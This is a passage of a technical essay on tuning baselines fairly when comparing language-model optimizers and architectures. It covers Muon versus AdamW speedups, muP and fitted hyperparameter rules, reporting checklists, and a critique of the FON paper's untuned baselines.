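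They did not run the same check for the other optimizers. The one-at-a-time search may also have missed better pairs of learning rate and weight decay, since the two interact.

### Turning a loss gap into a speedup

A difference of 0.02 in loss means little by itself, so Wen and colleagues converted it into training data saved. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses:

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

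If another optimizer reaches some loss with $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens, the curve gives the number of tokens $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is $D_{\text{AdamW}} / D_{\text{new}}$.

With 130 million weights, AdamW's losses were 3.529, 3.409, 3.322 and 3.262 at one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount. If $k$ is that multiple, the curve $3.116 + 0.414/\sqrt{k}$ fits all four losses to within about 0.001. Muon reached 3.296 at $k = 4$. For AdamW to reach 3.296, $\sqrt{k}$ would have to be

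$$\frac{0.414}{3.296 - 3.116} = 2.30$$

This makes $k$ about 5.29, so Muon's speedup is $5.29 / 4 = 1.32$.

The same calculation at eight times the Chinchilla amount, with a square-root curve fitted for each model size, gives these speedups:

| Weights | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.262 | 3.240 | 1.38 |
| 300 million | 3.043 | 3.032 | 1.23 |
| 520 million | 2.913 | 2.900 | 1.31 |
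| 1.2 billion | 2.752 | 2.748 | 1.11 |

Wen and colleagues summarize the trend as a fall in speedup from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The decline is uneven, and the last figure is uncertain because it depends on a loss gap of only 0.004. If better settings lowered AdamW's losses by 0.003, the speedup would be 1.03 times, while the same improvement in Muon's loss would make it 1.20. The search was only meant to find improvements larger than 0.003, so it can't rule out either case. On ten standard tests of language ability, the largest models averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, even though Muon had slightly lower loss.

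Wen and colleagues also fitted a loss formula for each optimizer and predicted that Muon's loss would be about 0.002 higher than AdamW's at 7 billion weights with the Chinchilla amount of text. The formulas' typical errors on the data used to fit them were larger than this, at 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, so the prediction is too uncertain to show which optimizer would do better.

### Where the larger claims came from

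Many papers had reported that a new optimizer trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. Several took their AdamW settings from OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, whose recipe sets a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. In their own runs with 130 million weights, AdamW's best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value. An optimizer no better than tuned AdamW could therefore appear twice as fast when compared with the untuned recipe.

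The paper that introduced SOAP tuned its AdamW baseline separately and claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times. Wen and colleagues measured SOAP's speedup at 1.2 to 1.3 times on models of 300 and 520 million weights. Of the claims they checked, this one was the closest to their own result, as we would expect if weak baselines explain much of the larger gaps in the others.

Giving two optimizers the same settings can make a comparison unfair. Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with about 0.1, so comparing them both at 0.1 would favor AdamW.

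A properly tuned baseline can still be weak if something else in the training setup is wrong. The developers of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, so the examples on each machine were related. This made training less stable, and AdamW needed a much lower learning rate than it could have used with proper shuffling. Wen and colleagues used fully shuffled data and found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

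When a team measures the loss also matters. The learning rate usually falls toward zero at the end of training, and the loss often drops quickly as it does. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times during this period. Some settings, such as a different weight decay, also made the loss fall faster early on but level off at a worse value. They therefore recommend comparing only final models. An earlier comparison that reported a twofold speedup for Muon had included models whose learning rate had not fully decayed, and Wen and colleagues think this may have favored Muon.

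### A second benchmark with a different ranking

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) tested many of the same optimizers as Wen and colleagues but ranked them differently. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. On their largest dense models, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly ahead of the rest. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, slower average of the gradients, and MARS adjusts each gradient according to how much it has changed since the last step. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS at all three sizes where they tested both, but they didn't test AdEMAMix.

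Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients measured on small batches are noisy, so methods that average the noise away should do better there. AdEMAMix's results fit this explanation, since it led for longer runs at both smaller batch sizes, but MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew.

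Transferred learning rates are a better explanation for the largest models, where the batches held about a million tokens. Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly guided by results on smaller models, while Wen and colleagues generally found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million weights. A check by Semenov and colleagues also supports this explanation. They tuned a model with 124 million weights on 2.1 billion tokens, then tried five learning rates on runs eight times as long. The best rate stayed the same for most optimizers, but SOAP and an improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so their best rate may have been higher still.

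Semenov and colleagues also showed that settings from a popular codebase can determine which optimizer ranks higher. SOAP's developers had reported that it beat AdamW, using code that lowered the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak and applied very little weight decay. When Semenov and colleagues lowered the rate to a hundredth of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million weights.

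### Keeping the best settings stable with muP

One of the two main ways to transfer hyperparameters is to change how the model is set up so that their best values stay roughly the same as it grows. The best-known version is muP (maximal update parameterization).

Each output of a layer is a sum over the layer's inputs. Adam changes every weight by about $\eta$ per step, in directions that tend to match the inputs, so the effects add up instead of canceling. With $d$ inputs, one step changes the output by roughly $\eta d$. A layer twice as wide therefore changes twice as much at the same learning rate, and may become unstable. Under muP, the learning rate for these layers falls as the width grows:

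$$\eta(d) = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{d_{\text{small}}}{d}$$

If a learning rate of 0.006 works best for a model of width 512, the rule gives 0.002 for a width of 1,536. With Muon, the learning rate for a square matrix stays the same at any width, because the updates already have a fixed strength in every direction.

*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports that, of the learning rates tried, the one that worked best on a model with about 2 million weights was also the best on one with 10 billion. The large model differed only in width and trained for the same number of steps, which are the conditions muP was designed for.

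*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that with muP, a learning rate tuned at one model width also worked at other widths, but longer training runs needed lower rates. It fitted a rule in which the learning rate falls with the cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long gets half the rate.

Weight decay complicates the transfer because the shrinkage per step is $\eta\lambda$. When muP divides $\eta$ by three, the shrinkage also falls to a third unless the team multiplies $\lambda$ by three. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that several earlier studies found learning rates transfer better when the shrinkage stays constant. The paper argues that keeping it constant eventually cancels muP's own scaling during training, and that weight decay therefore accounts for much of the successful transfer.

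### Does the advantage really shrink with size?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline that Wen and colleagues found and suspect that badly transferred hyperparameters caused it. Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about $0.02/0.05 = 40\%$ in compute.

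They used the same model shapes as Wen and colleagues and tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million weights. For larger models, they set the learning rate by muP and made the weight decay per step inversely proportional to the width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When they instead kept the learning rate and weight decay constant across model sizes, the advantage quickly disappeared. They checked the transferred settings by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models, and none of these changes improved the results for any of the four optimizers.

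Lowering both the learning rate and the weight decay in proportion to width works well for AdamW. When they applied this rule to Muon, its advantage at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1, close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW is therefore enough to produce such a decline.

This doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Wen and colleagues, who fitted a separate learning-rate rule for Muon. The weakest point in their procedure is Muon's weight decay, which they stopped tuning after the first phase. They used $\lambda = 0.1$ in all their Muon runs at 1.2 billion weights. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, if the learning rate stays the same, $\lambda$ should fall by two thirds between their smallest and largest models. Their test for which hyperparameters to stop tuning also allowed losses up to 0.0064 above the best. Muon's lead at 1.2 billion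 weights and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data was only 0.004, so a weight decay could pass the test and still make Muon's advantage look smaller than it is.

Qiu and colleagues also used smaller batches, different text and only about 20 tokens per weight in these comparisons. Wen and colleagues' October 2026 revision keeps the figure of 1.1. Trying several values of $\lambda$ for Muon in their largest runs would directly test the objection. Until someone does, the evidence that Muon is faster on small models is much stronger than the evidence that its advantage disappears on large ones.

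### Predicting settings from fitted rules

The other way to transfer settings is to find the best values for many small models and fit a formula to them, as Wen and colleagues did in their third phase. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this on a huge scale, training 3,700 models with AdamW in nearly a million hours on graphics processors. Their rules for the learning rate and the batch size $B$ (in tokens) are

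$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

For a model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the fitted rules give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out when fitting the rules, then trained 120 such models with different settings. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest.

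That is accurate enough for building a model, but perhaps not for comparing two. At a loss of 2.75, a difference of 0.09% is about 0.0025, which is more than half of Muon's lead over AdamW at 1.2 billion weights.

Fitted rules can also disagree about whether to raise or lower the learning rate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted their own rule to models with 550 million to 3 billion weights. The table shows how each rule changes the learning rate.

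| Rule | Twice the weights | Twice the training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | −39% | +24% |
| Zhou and colleagues | −14% | −22% |

A likely reason is that Li and colleagues increase the batch size along with the data, and larger batches usually allow higher learning rates. Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 4 million tokens and held the learning rate constant after the warm-up, while Li and colleagues lowered it gradually. A team that copies either rule without its batch size and schedule may change the learning rate in the wrong direction.

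Zhou and colleagues then tested their rule against muP at a much larger scale. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens each. These models use only part of their weights for each token (530 million and 1.3 billion, respectively). At both sizes, the model with the fitted learning rate scored consistently higher than the muP model on English and Chinese multiple-choice tests, both during training and at the end.

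muP adjusts the learning rate for each part of a model because some parts might otherwise learn too little. Zhou and colleagues looked for this problem and didn't find it. They tuned separate learning rates for four parts of the model and trained the 4-billion-weight version on 120 billion tokens. Its validation loss was almost identical to that of a model with one learning rate throughout.

Their result is strong evidence against relying on muP alone at this scale, but it doesn't show which part of the transfer failed. They tuned the muP settings on a model with 2 billion weights, so the smaller target was only twice that size, a much easier jump than from 2 million to 10 billion in the 2024 study. Their version also combined muP with rules for depth, weight decay and training length, and any of these could have caused the failure. The result is compatible with that of Qiu and colleagues,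 who showed that muP works better than leaving the settings unchanged but did not compare it with a fitted rule.

### A careful comparison on one graphics processor

A small team that can't train thousands of models can still test whether its conclusion holds as models grow. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) used a single NVIDIA T4, an inexpensive graphics processor, to compare ordinary Muon with Muon-SW, a variant that reduces the weight decay as the learning rate falls. The models had 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active weights (those used for each token), and each trained on 120 tokens per active weight. Xin kept the mix of text and the number of repetitions the same at every size.

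Weight decay acts through the product $\eta\lambda$, so Xin searched over the learning rate $\eta$ and that product instead of over $\eta$ and $\lambda$. The search covered both for the smallest models but only the product for the two larger sizes. The table gives Muon-SW's lead in bits per byte of text, using the search over the product for all three sizes.

| Active weights | Lead with shared settings | Lead after tuning both | Share that remains |
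|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

About 90% of Muon-SW's lead over ordinary Muon at the smallest size came from settings that suited ordinary Muon badly. When Xin tuned the learning rate too, the lead was 0.0026, and Muon-SW won with all four seeds. It is less certain that the tuned lead grows with size, because the evidence is only three points, with one seed at each of the larger sizes, and some of the best values lay beyond the range that Xin searched.

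Xin also used the two smaller sizes to predict the best settings for the largest. The predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 for ordinary Muon and 1.5 for Muon-SW, and using them raised the losses by 0.0014 and 0.0020, respectively. Xin warns that transferred settings would misstate the gap. Here the two errors mostly cancel, and Muon-SW still leads by 0.0045 when both methods use predicted settings. The comparison would be much less accurate if only one method used them. Tuning only ordinary Muon, for example, would shrink the lead to 0.0031.

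### A minimum protocol for a small budget

A small team's best option is usually to compare methods at a size where it can afford at least three runs of each, and limit its claim to that size. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the data mix, the number of tokens per weight and the batch size policy for all model sizes. Check that the code really shuffles the data.
2. At the smallest size, search the learning rate and weight decay together for both methods, starting from their published settings. Steps of a factor of two are fine enough for a first search. Widen the range if the best value is at its edge.
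3. Retrain both methods at this size with several new seeds to measure the noise.
4. Repeat a shorter search at an intermediate size. If a method's best values have moved, assume they will keep moving, and predict the values for the largest size separately for each method.
5. At the largest size, run both methods with the predicted learning rate, half of it and twice it. If the best result is at either end, try the next value in that direction before comparing.
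6. Let every run finish its learning rate schedule, and compare only the final models.
7. Work out how much the result would change if either method's loss were lower by the likely tuning error. If that could reverse the ranking, report that the comparison found no clear winner.

If the budget runs short partway through, the remaining trials should go to the baseline.

On Xin's hardware, one run takes about half an hour at the smallest size, 1.8 hours at the middle size and 23 hours at the largest. If a team runs 15 trials and four extra seeds at the smallest size, five trials at the middle size and three at the largest, each method takes about 88 hours, and the two together take just over a week. Running all 15 trials at the largest size would take about 29 days for both methods.

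## Reporting a comparison and judging a published one

Most search software logs every trial, so a team that has tuned both methods already has nearly all the information readers need to judge the result. The paper should report the same eight items for both the baseline and the new method.

| Item | What to state | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the settings | Inventors' values, a new search, or values shared with another method | Whether anyone chose the settings for this method, data and model size |
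| Search space | Each hyperparameter varied, its range and its spacing | Whether good values could have been outside the range |
| Number of trials | All trials for each method, including failed and early ones | Whether one method had a larger budget |
| Selection criterion | The score and the dataset that decided the winner | Whether test data influenced the choice |
| Validation score | The winner's score, beside its test score | Whether luck inflated the winner's score, and whether a rerun matches |
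| Chosen values | Every setting of the winner, including fixed ones | Whether the best value was at the edge of its range |
| Seeds | Number of final runs, their average and their spread | Whether the gap is larger than the noise |
| Computing cost | Hardware, hours per trial and total hours | Whether equal trials meant equal time |

Chosen hyperparameter values are much more informative when reported with the search space. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues list both for their sentiment classifiers. Their convolutional network did best with a learning rate of 0.0008, far from either end of its range (0.000001 to 0.1). For each of four parts of their GloVe classifier, they tried one, two or three layers, and the best trial used three in all but one part. Four layers might have done better, but readers who saw only the chosen values wouldn't know that three was the most tried.

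When a paper reports validation scores, other researchers can check a rerun without using the test set. This matters on benchmarks such as GLUE, where the leading systems' test scores can differ by a tenth of a percentage point, while the gap between validation and test scores can be a point or more. Papers also need to state whether a reported score is an average or a maximum. Dodge and colleagues praise a 2018 extension of BERT for reporting the distribution of its validation scores. Its developers picked the best of 20 or 100 random starts, so a single run would usually score lower.

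### How reporting has changed since 2018

Dodge and colleagues checked how often papers gave this information by reading 50 randomly chosen papers with modeling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a major language-processing conference. None included every item on the researchers' list.

| Reported item | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| At least some of the best settings | 74% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
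| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Search bounds | 8% |

Readers could often copy a paper's settings but could rarely tell how thoroughly anyone had searched for them. Only four papers (8%) reported search bounds, and because the sample was small, the true share could be from 2% to 19%.

Conferences responded in 2020 by making authors fill in a checklist based on this work. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. By their authors' account, accepted papers reported eight of ten items more often than the 2018 papers did. Part of that increase may not be real, because the 2018 figures came from reading the papers and the later ones from authors' own answers. At another conference in 2019, 38.8% of authors said their submission included code, but reviewers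 confirmed this for only 27.7%. Reporting rates also barely changed across the four conferences.

In the same data, 22% of submissions had "not applicable" as the answer to every hyperparameter question. That answer makes sense for a paper that trains no models, but some authors explained that they had used hyperparameters from earlier work, which readers need to know when judging a comparison.

ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language-processing conferences, now uses a broader checklist. Authors must say whether they reported their hyperparameter search, the best values, and the computing used for all experiments, not just the final runs. Under the guidance, they should also name the data they tuned on, state whether each result is a single run, an average or a maximum, and give a validation score with each test score. They may answer "No" if they give a reason. No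 question covers baselines separately, so authors can truthfully answer "Yes" after describing only the search for their own method.

EMNLP 2025 published each accepted paper with its completed Responsible NLP checklist. ACL Rolling Review announced this rule, which also applies to later conferences in the same group, in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined all 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for "No" answers were empty or very short (about ten words or fewer). They acknowledge that word count is a crude measure, since ten words can be enough. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered "No" to a general question but "Yes" to one that depended on it. The abstract gives 6%, but the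 counts for each part of the checklist support the higher figure.

Authors took more care over the questions about experiments, where only 2.8% of checklists had such a contradiction. Jinnath and Zhao's audit shows that many authors fill in the checklist carelessly, but they didn't check the "Yes" answers against the papers, so we can't tell from it how many authors now report search bounds or the number of trials.

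The machine learning conference NeurIPS has its own checklist. Under its 2026 guidelines, *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, authors should match their claims to how far the results can be expected to generalize. In an older version, NeurIPS asked for hyperparameters and "how they were chosen", as well as error bars. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) had a language model fill in the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 papers. The model's answers about experimental settings were among those that agreed best with human readers, although it missed details in separate supplementary files. A similar tool could be used to check authors' "Yes" answers with little effort, but only to confirm that a paper describes a search, not that the search was fair.

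One checklist, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), requires authors to justify "that model comparisons are against appropriate baselines". Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for scientists who use machine learning to answer questions in other fields, not for papers that propose new methods, though they say parts of it could help there too. The baseline item would suit such papers well because authors would have to explain why a baseline is appropriate, and a statement like "We used the default settings" only describes it.

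### When disclosure is enough

A paper can report everything and still compare a tuned method with an undertuned baseline. The *Reproducibility FAQs* from ACL's 2021 conference state that covering every checklist item is not necessarily enough for reproducibility. Even a perfectly reproducible comparison can be unfair, since repeating an unfair one exactly would give the same misleading gap. Readers who see only the abstract, and later authors who copy the score into a new table, will also probably miss a sentence about tuning in the methods section.

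Still, disclosure may be the best a team can do when it lacks the computing power to retune the baseline. If one training run uses most of the team's computing budget, requiring ten more for the baseline would leave only the richest laboratories able to publish comparisons at that size. A paper with an untuned baseline and a full record of its settings is more useful than no paper, because a team with more computing power can see which trials are missing and run only those. Dodge and colleagues doubted that any simple rule could make a comparison fair, so they concentrated on better reporting of experiments people had already run.

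Disclosing missing trials is enough if the paper limits its claim to what it tested, in both the abstract and the methods section. Disclosure is a poor excuse for omitting trials that would take an afternoon.

### Questions for judging a published comparison

A reader can go through these questions in order. If the paper doesn't answer one, it is safest to assume the answer less favorable to the new method.

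1. Did the authors run the baseline themselves, with the same data and scoring? If they copied its score, do the conditions for copying hold?
2. Who chose the baseline's settings, and for what data and model size?
3. Could the search have found good settings for the baseline, given its ranges and number of trials? Were the best values away from the edges?
4. Do the reported scores come from data that played no part in choosing the settings?
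5. Is the gap larger than the variation between final runs, and would it survive a plausible tuning error?
6. Do the claims go beyond the data, model sizes and training lengths that the authors tested?

The answers to the first three questions set an upper limit on what a win for the new method can show.

| How the baseline got its score | Strongest claim if the new method wins |
|---|---|
| Copied, and the data or scoring may differ | The new method reached this score |
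| Rerun, but with no account of its settings | The new method beat this version of the baseline |
| Shared settings, chosen for the new method | The new method is better at these settings |
| Inventors' settings, with no search on the new data | The new method beats the baseline without retuning |
| Shared settings, from a thorough search for the baseline | The new method beats the tuned baseline, and tuning it might widen the lead |
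| Separate, similarly thorough searches | The new method is better when both are tuned |

How strong a claim shared settings can support depends on which method they were chosen for. If the winner had the larger tuning budget, the claim has to include that. A claim about methods in general also needs several final runs of each method and scores on data not used for training or tuning. Without these, the paper shows only that one trained model outscored another.

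### Judging the FON comparison

*FON* (Hu, Pan and Hu, 2026) compares a new language model design of the same name with two established ones, the Transformer and Mamba2. In a Transformer, each word can draw directly on every earlier word. Mamba2 instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. FON does not use word-by-word lookup either. Its main part combines information from a set of learned distances back in the text, and a small second part helps it fill in gaps.

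All the models used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 16 sequences per batch. Hu and colleagues chose these values while developing FON. They disclose this, say they did not remove any resulting bias toward FON, and leave a hyperparameter search for the baselines to future work.

The table gives perplexities for models with about 30 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text with and without a share of artificial exercises such as sorting and arithmetic. Lower perplexity is better.

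| Model | Text and exercises | Text only, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 197.73 | 150.05 |
| Mamba2 | 152.53 | 115.60 |
| FON | 131.03 | 106.30 |
| FON's lead over Mamba2 | 14.1% | 8.0% |

Variation between seeds doesn't explain FON's lead. On text only, FON's worst run beat Mamba2's best, 107.31 to 114.27. The average gap is 9.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 12. The paper therefore supports the claim that FON is better than these two baselines at these settings and with this much training.

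Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that FON would beat a tuned Transformer or a tuned Mamba2. They write that both baselines perform at the level reported in the literature for models of this size, but they cite no scores. Even if that is right, both could be undertuned, like the LSTM that Melis and colleagues ran with Penn Treebank settings.

The paper's own results show that choices made for FON can matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues fixed the share of exercises early in the project, and removing the exercises cut FON's lead over Mamba2 from 14.1% to 8.0%. The number of layers also had a large effect. With exercises, a 4-layer Transformer scored 197.73 and a 10-layer one scored 149.08, although the 10-layer model also had 15% more weights. The caption to the main chart gives FON's lead over all the deeper baselines as 19.9% to 33.7%, but the lead calculated from the paper's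 scores is 12.1% over the 10-layer Transformer and 6.0% over a version of Mamba2 that uses its layers twice.

The FON paper concludes that the model's advantage comes from how it mixes information rather than from depth. The results for deeper baselines make it unlikely that depth explains the whole lead, but those baselines used the same settings, so undertuning could still explain much of it.

The comparison within FON is more even, because Hu and colleagues developed its versions together. A version that uses its main layers twice had a perplexity of 126.75 with the gap-filling part and 127.54 without it. Hu and colleagues conclude that this part makes no measurable difference, which is a fair reading at these settings.

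FON's results also come from very short training, with 2.7 tokens per weight, while a compute-efficient run would use about 20. In the current code, one FON step takes 6.5 times as long as a Transformer step, so in the same number of hours someone could train the Transformer on far more text and might get a better model.

### The cheapest runs that would settle it

Hu and colleagues report perplexity on the validation set. The easiest way to improve the comparison is to score their existing models on the test set. This requires no further training and would remove any advantage FON gained from being developed on the validation data.

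The next step is to vary the baselines' learning rate. It is 0.0003, well below the 0.001 to 0.008 used in the larger optimizer comparisons by Semenov and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. Those studies mostly used much larger batches, so their values may not suit FON's setup, but they are a good reason to try rates above 0.0003.

Mamba2 is the closest baseline to FON on text only, and four more runs would test it at learning rates of 0.00015, 0.0006, 0.0012 and 0.0024. The 10-layer Transformer is also worth testing, because it has no reported score on text only. If the extra layers helped there as much as they did with exercises, it would score about 113 even before tuning. It needs five runs, one at each of those four rates and one at 0.0003. One seed per rate is enough at first, since the gap to FON is several times the variation between runs.

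Based on the paper's timings, a full run should take about 20 minutes for the 4-layer Transformer and two hours for FON. The 10-layer Transformer should take less than an hour. Even if Mamba2 is as slow as FON, all nine runs would fit into about half a day on one GPU, while the whole project used several hundred hours.

If both baselines stay well behind 106.30, FON still leads after learning-rate tuning at this size, and the remaining doubts are about weight decay, batch size and longer training. If either baseline comes close or gets ahead, FON needs the same search before anyone can rank them, because its own settings may not be the best either. That search would add about eight hours. Either way, the leading settings for each design should then be run with three new seeds.

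### A model report

The following example shows how a paper could report all eight items briefly. All of its numbers are invented.

> The new method scored 85.0% on the test set and the baseline 84.3%, averaged over five new seeds each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 to 1.2 points. The interval covers variation between training runs but not the choice of test examples. Each method had 40 trials, and the new method's 40 include all 12 from its development. The baseline's first trial used its inventors' settings, which scored 83.9% on the validation set. No chosen hyperparameter value was at the edge of its search range. These results support the claim that the new method is better when both are tuned, on this dataset and at this model size. They don't show which is better without tuning.

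| | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Source of settings | Inventors' values, then random search | Development trials, then random search |
| Learning rate range (logarithmic) | 0.00001 to 0.003 | 0.00003 to 0.01 |
| Dropout range | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Fixed settings | Batch size 32, 10 epochs | Batch size 32, 10 epochs |
| Trials (failed) | 40 (3) | 40 (6) |
| Selection criterion | Accuracy on 4,000 validation examples | Accuracy on 4,000 validation examples |
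| Chosen learning rate and dropout | 0.0002 and 0.2 | 0.0009 and 0.1 |
| Best validation accuracy | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| Test accuracy, five new seeds | 84.3% ± 0.3 | 85.0% ± 0.4 |
| Hours per trial, on one graphics processor | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total hours, search and final runs | 22.5 | 27 |
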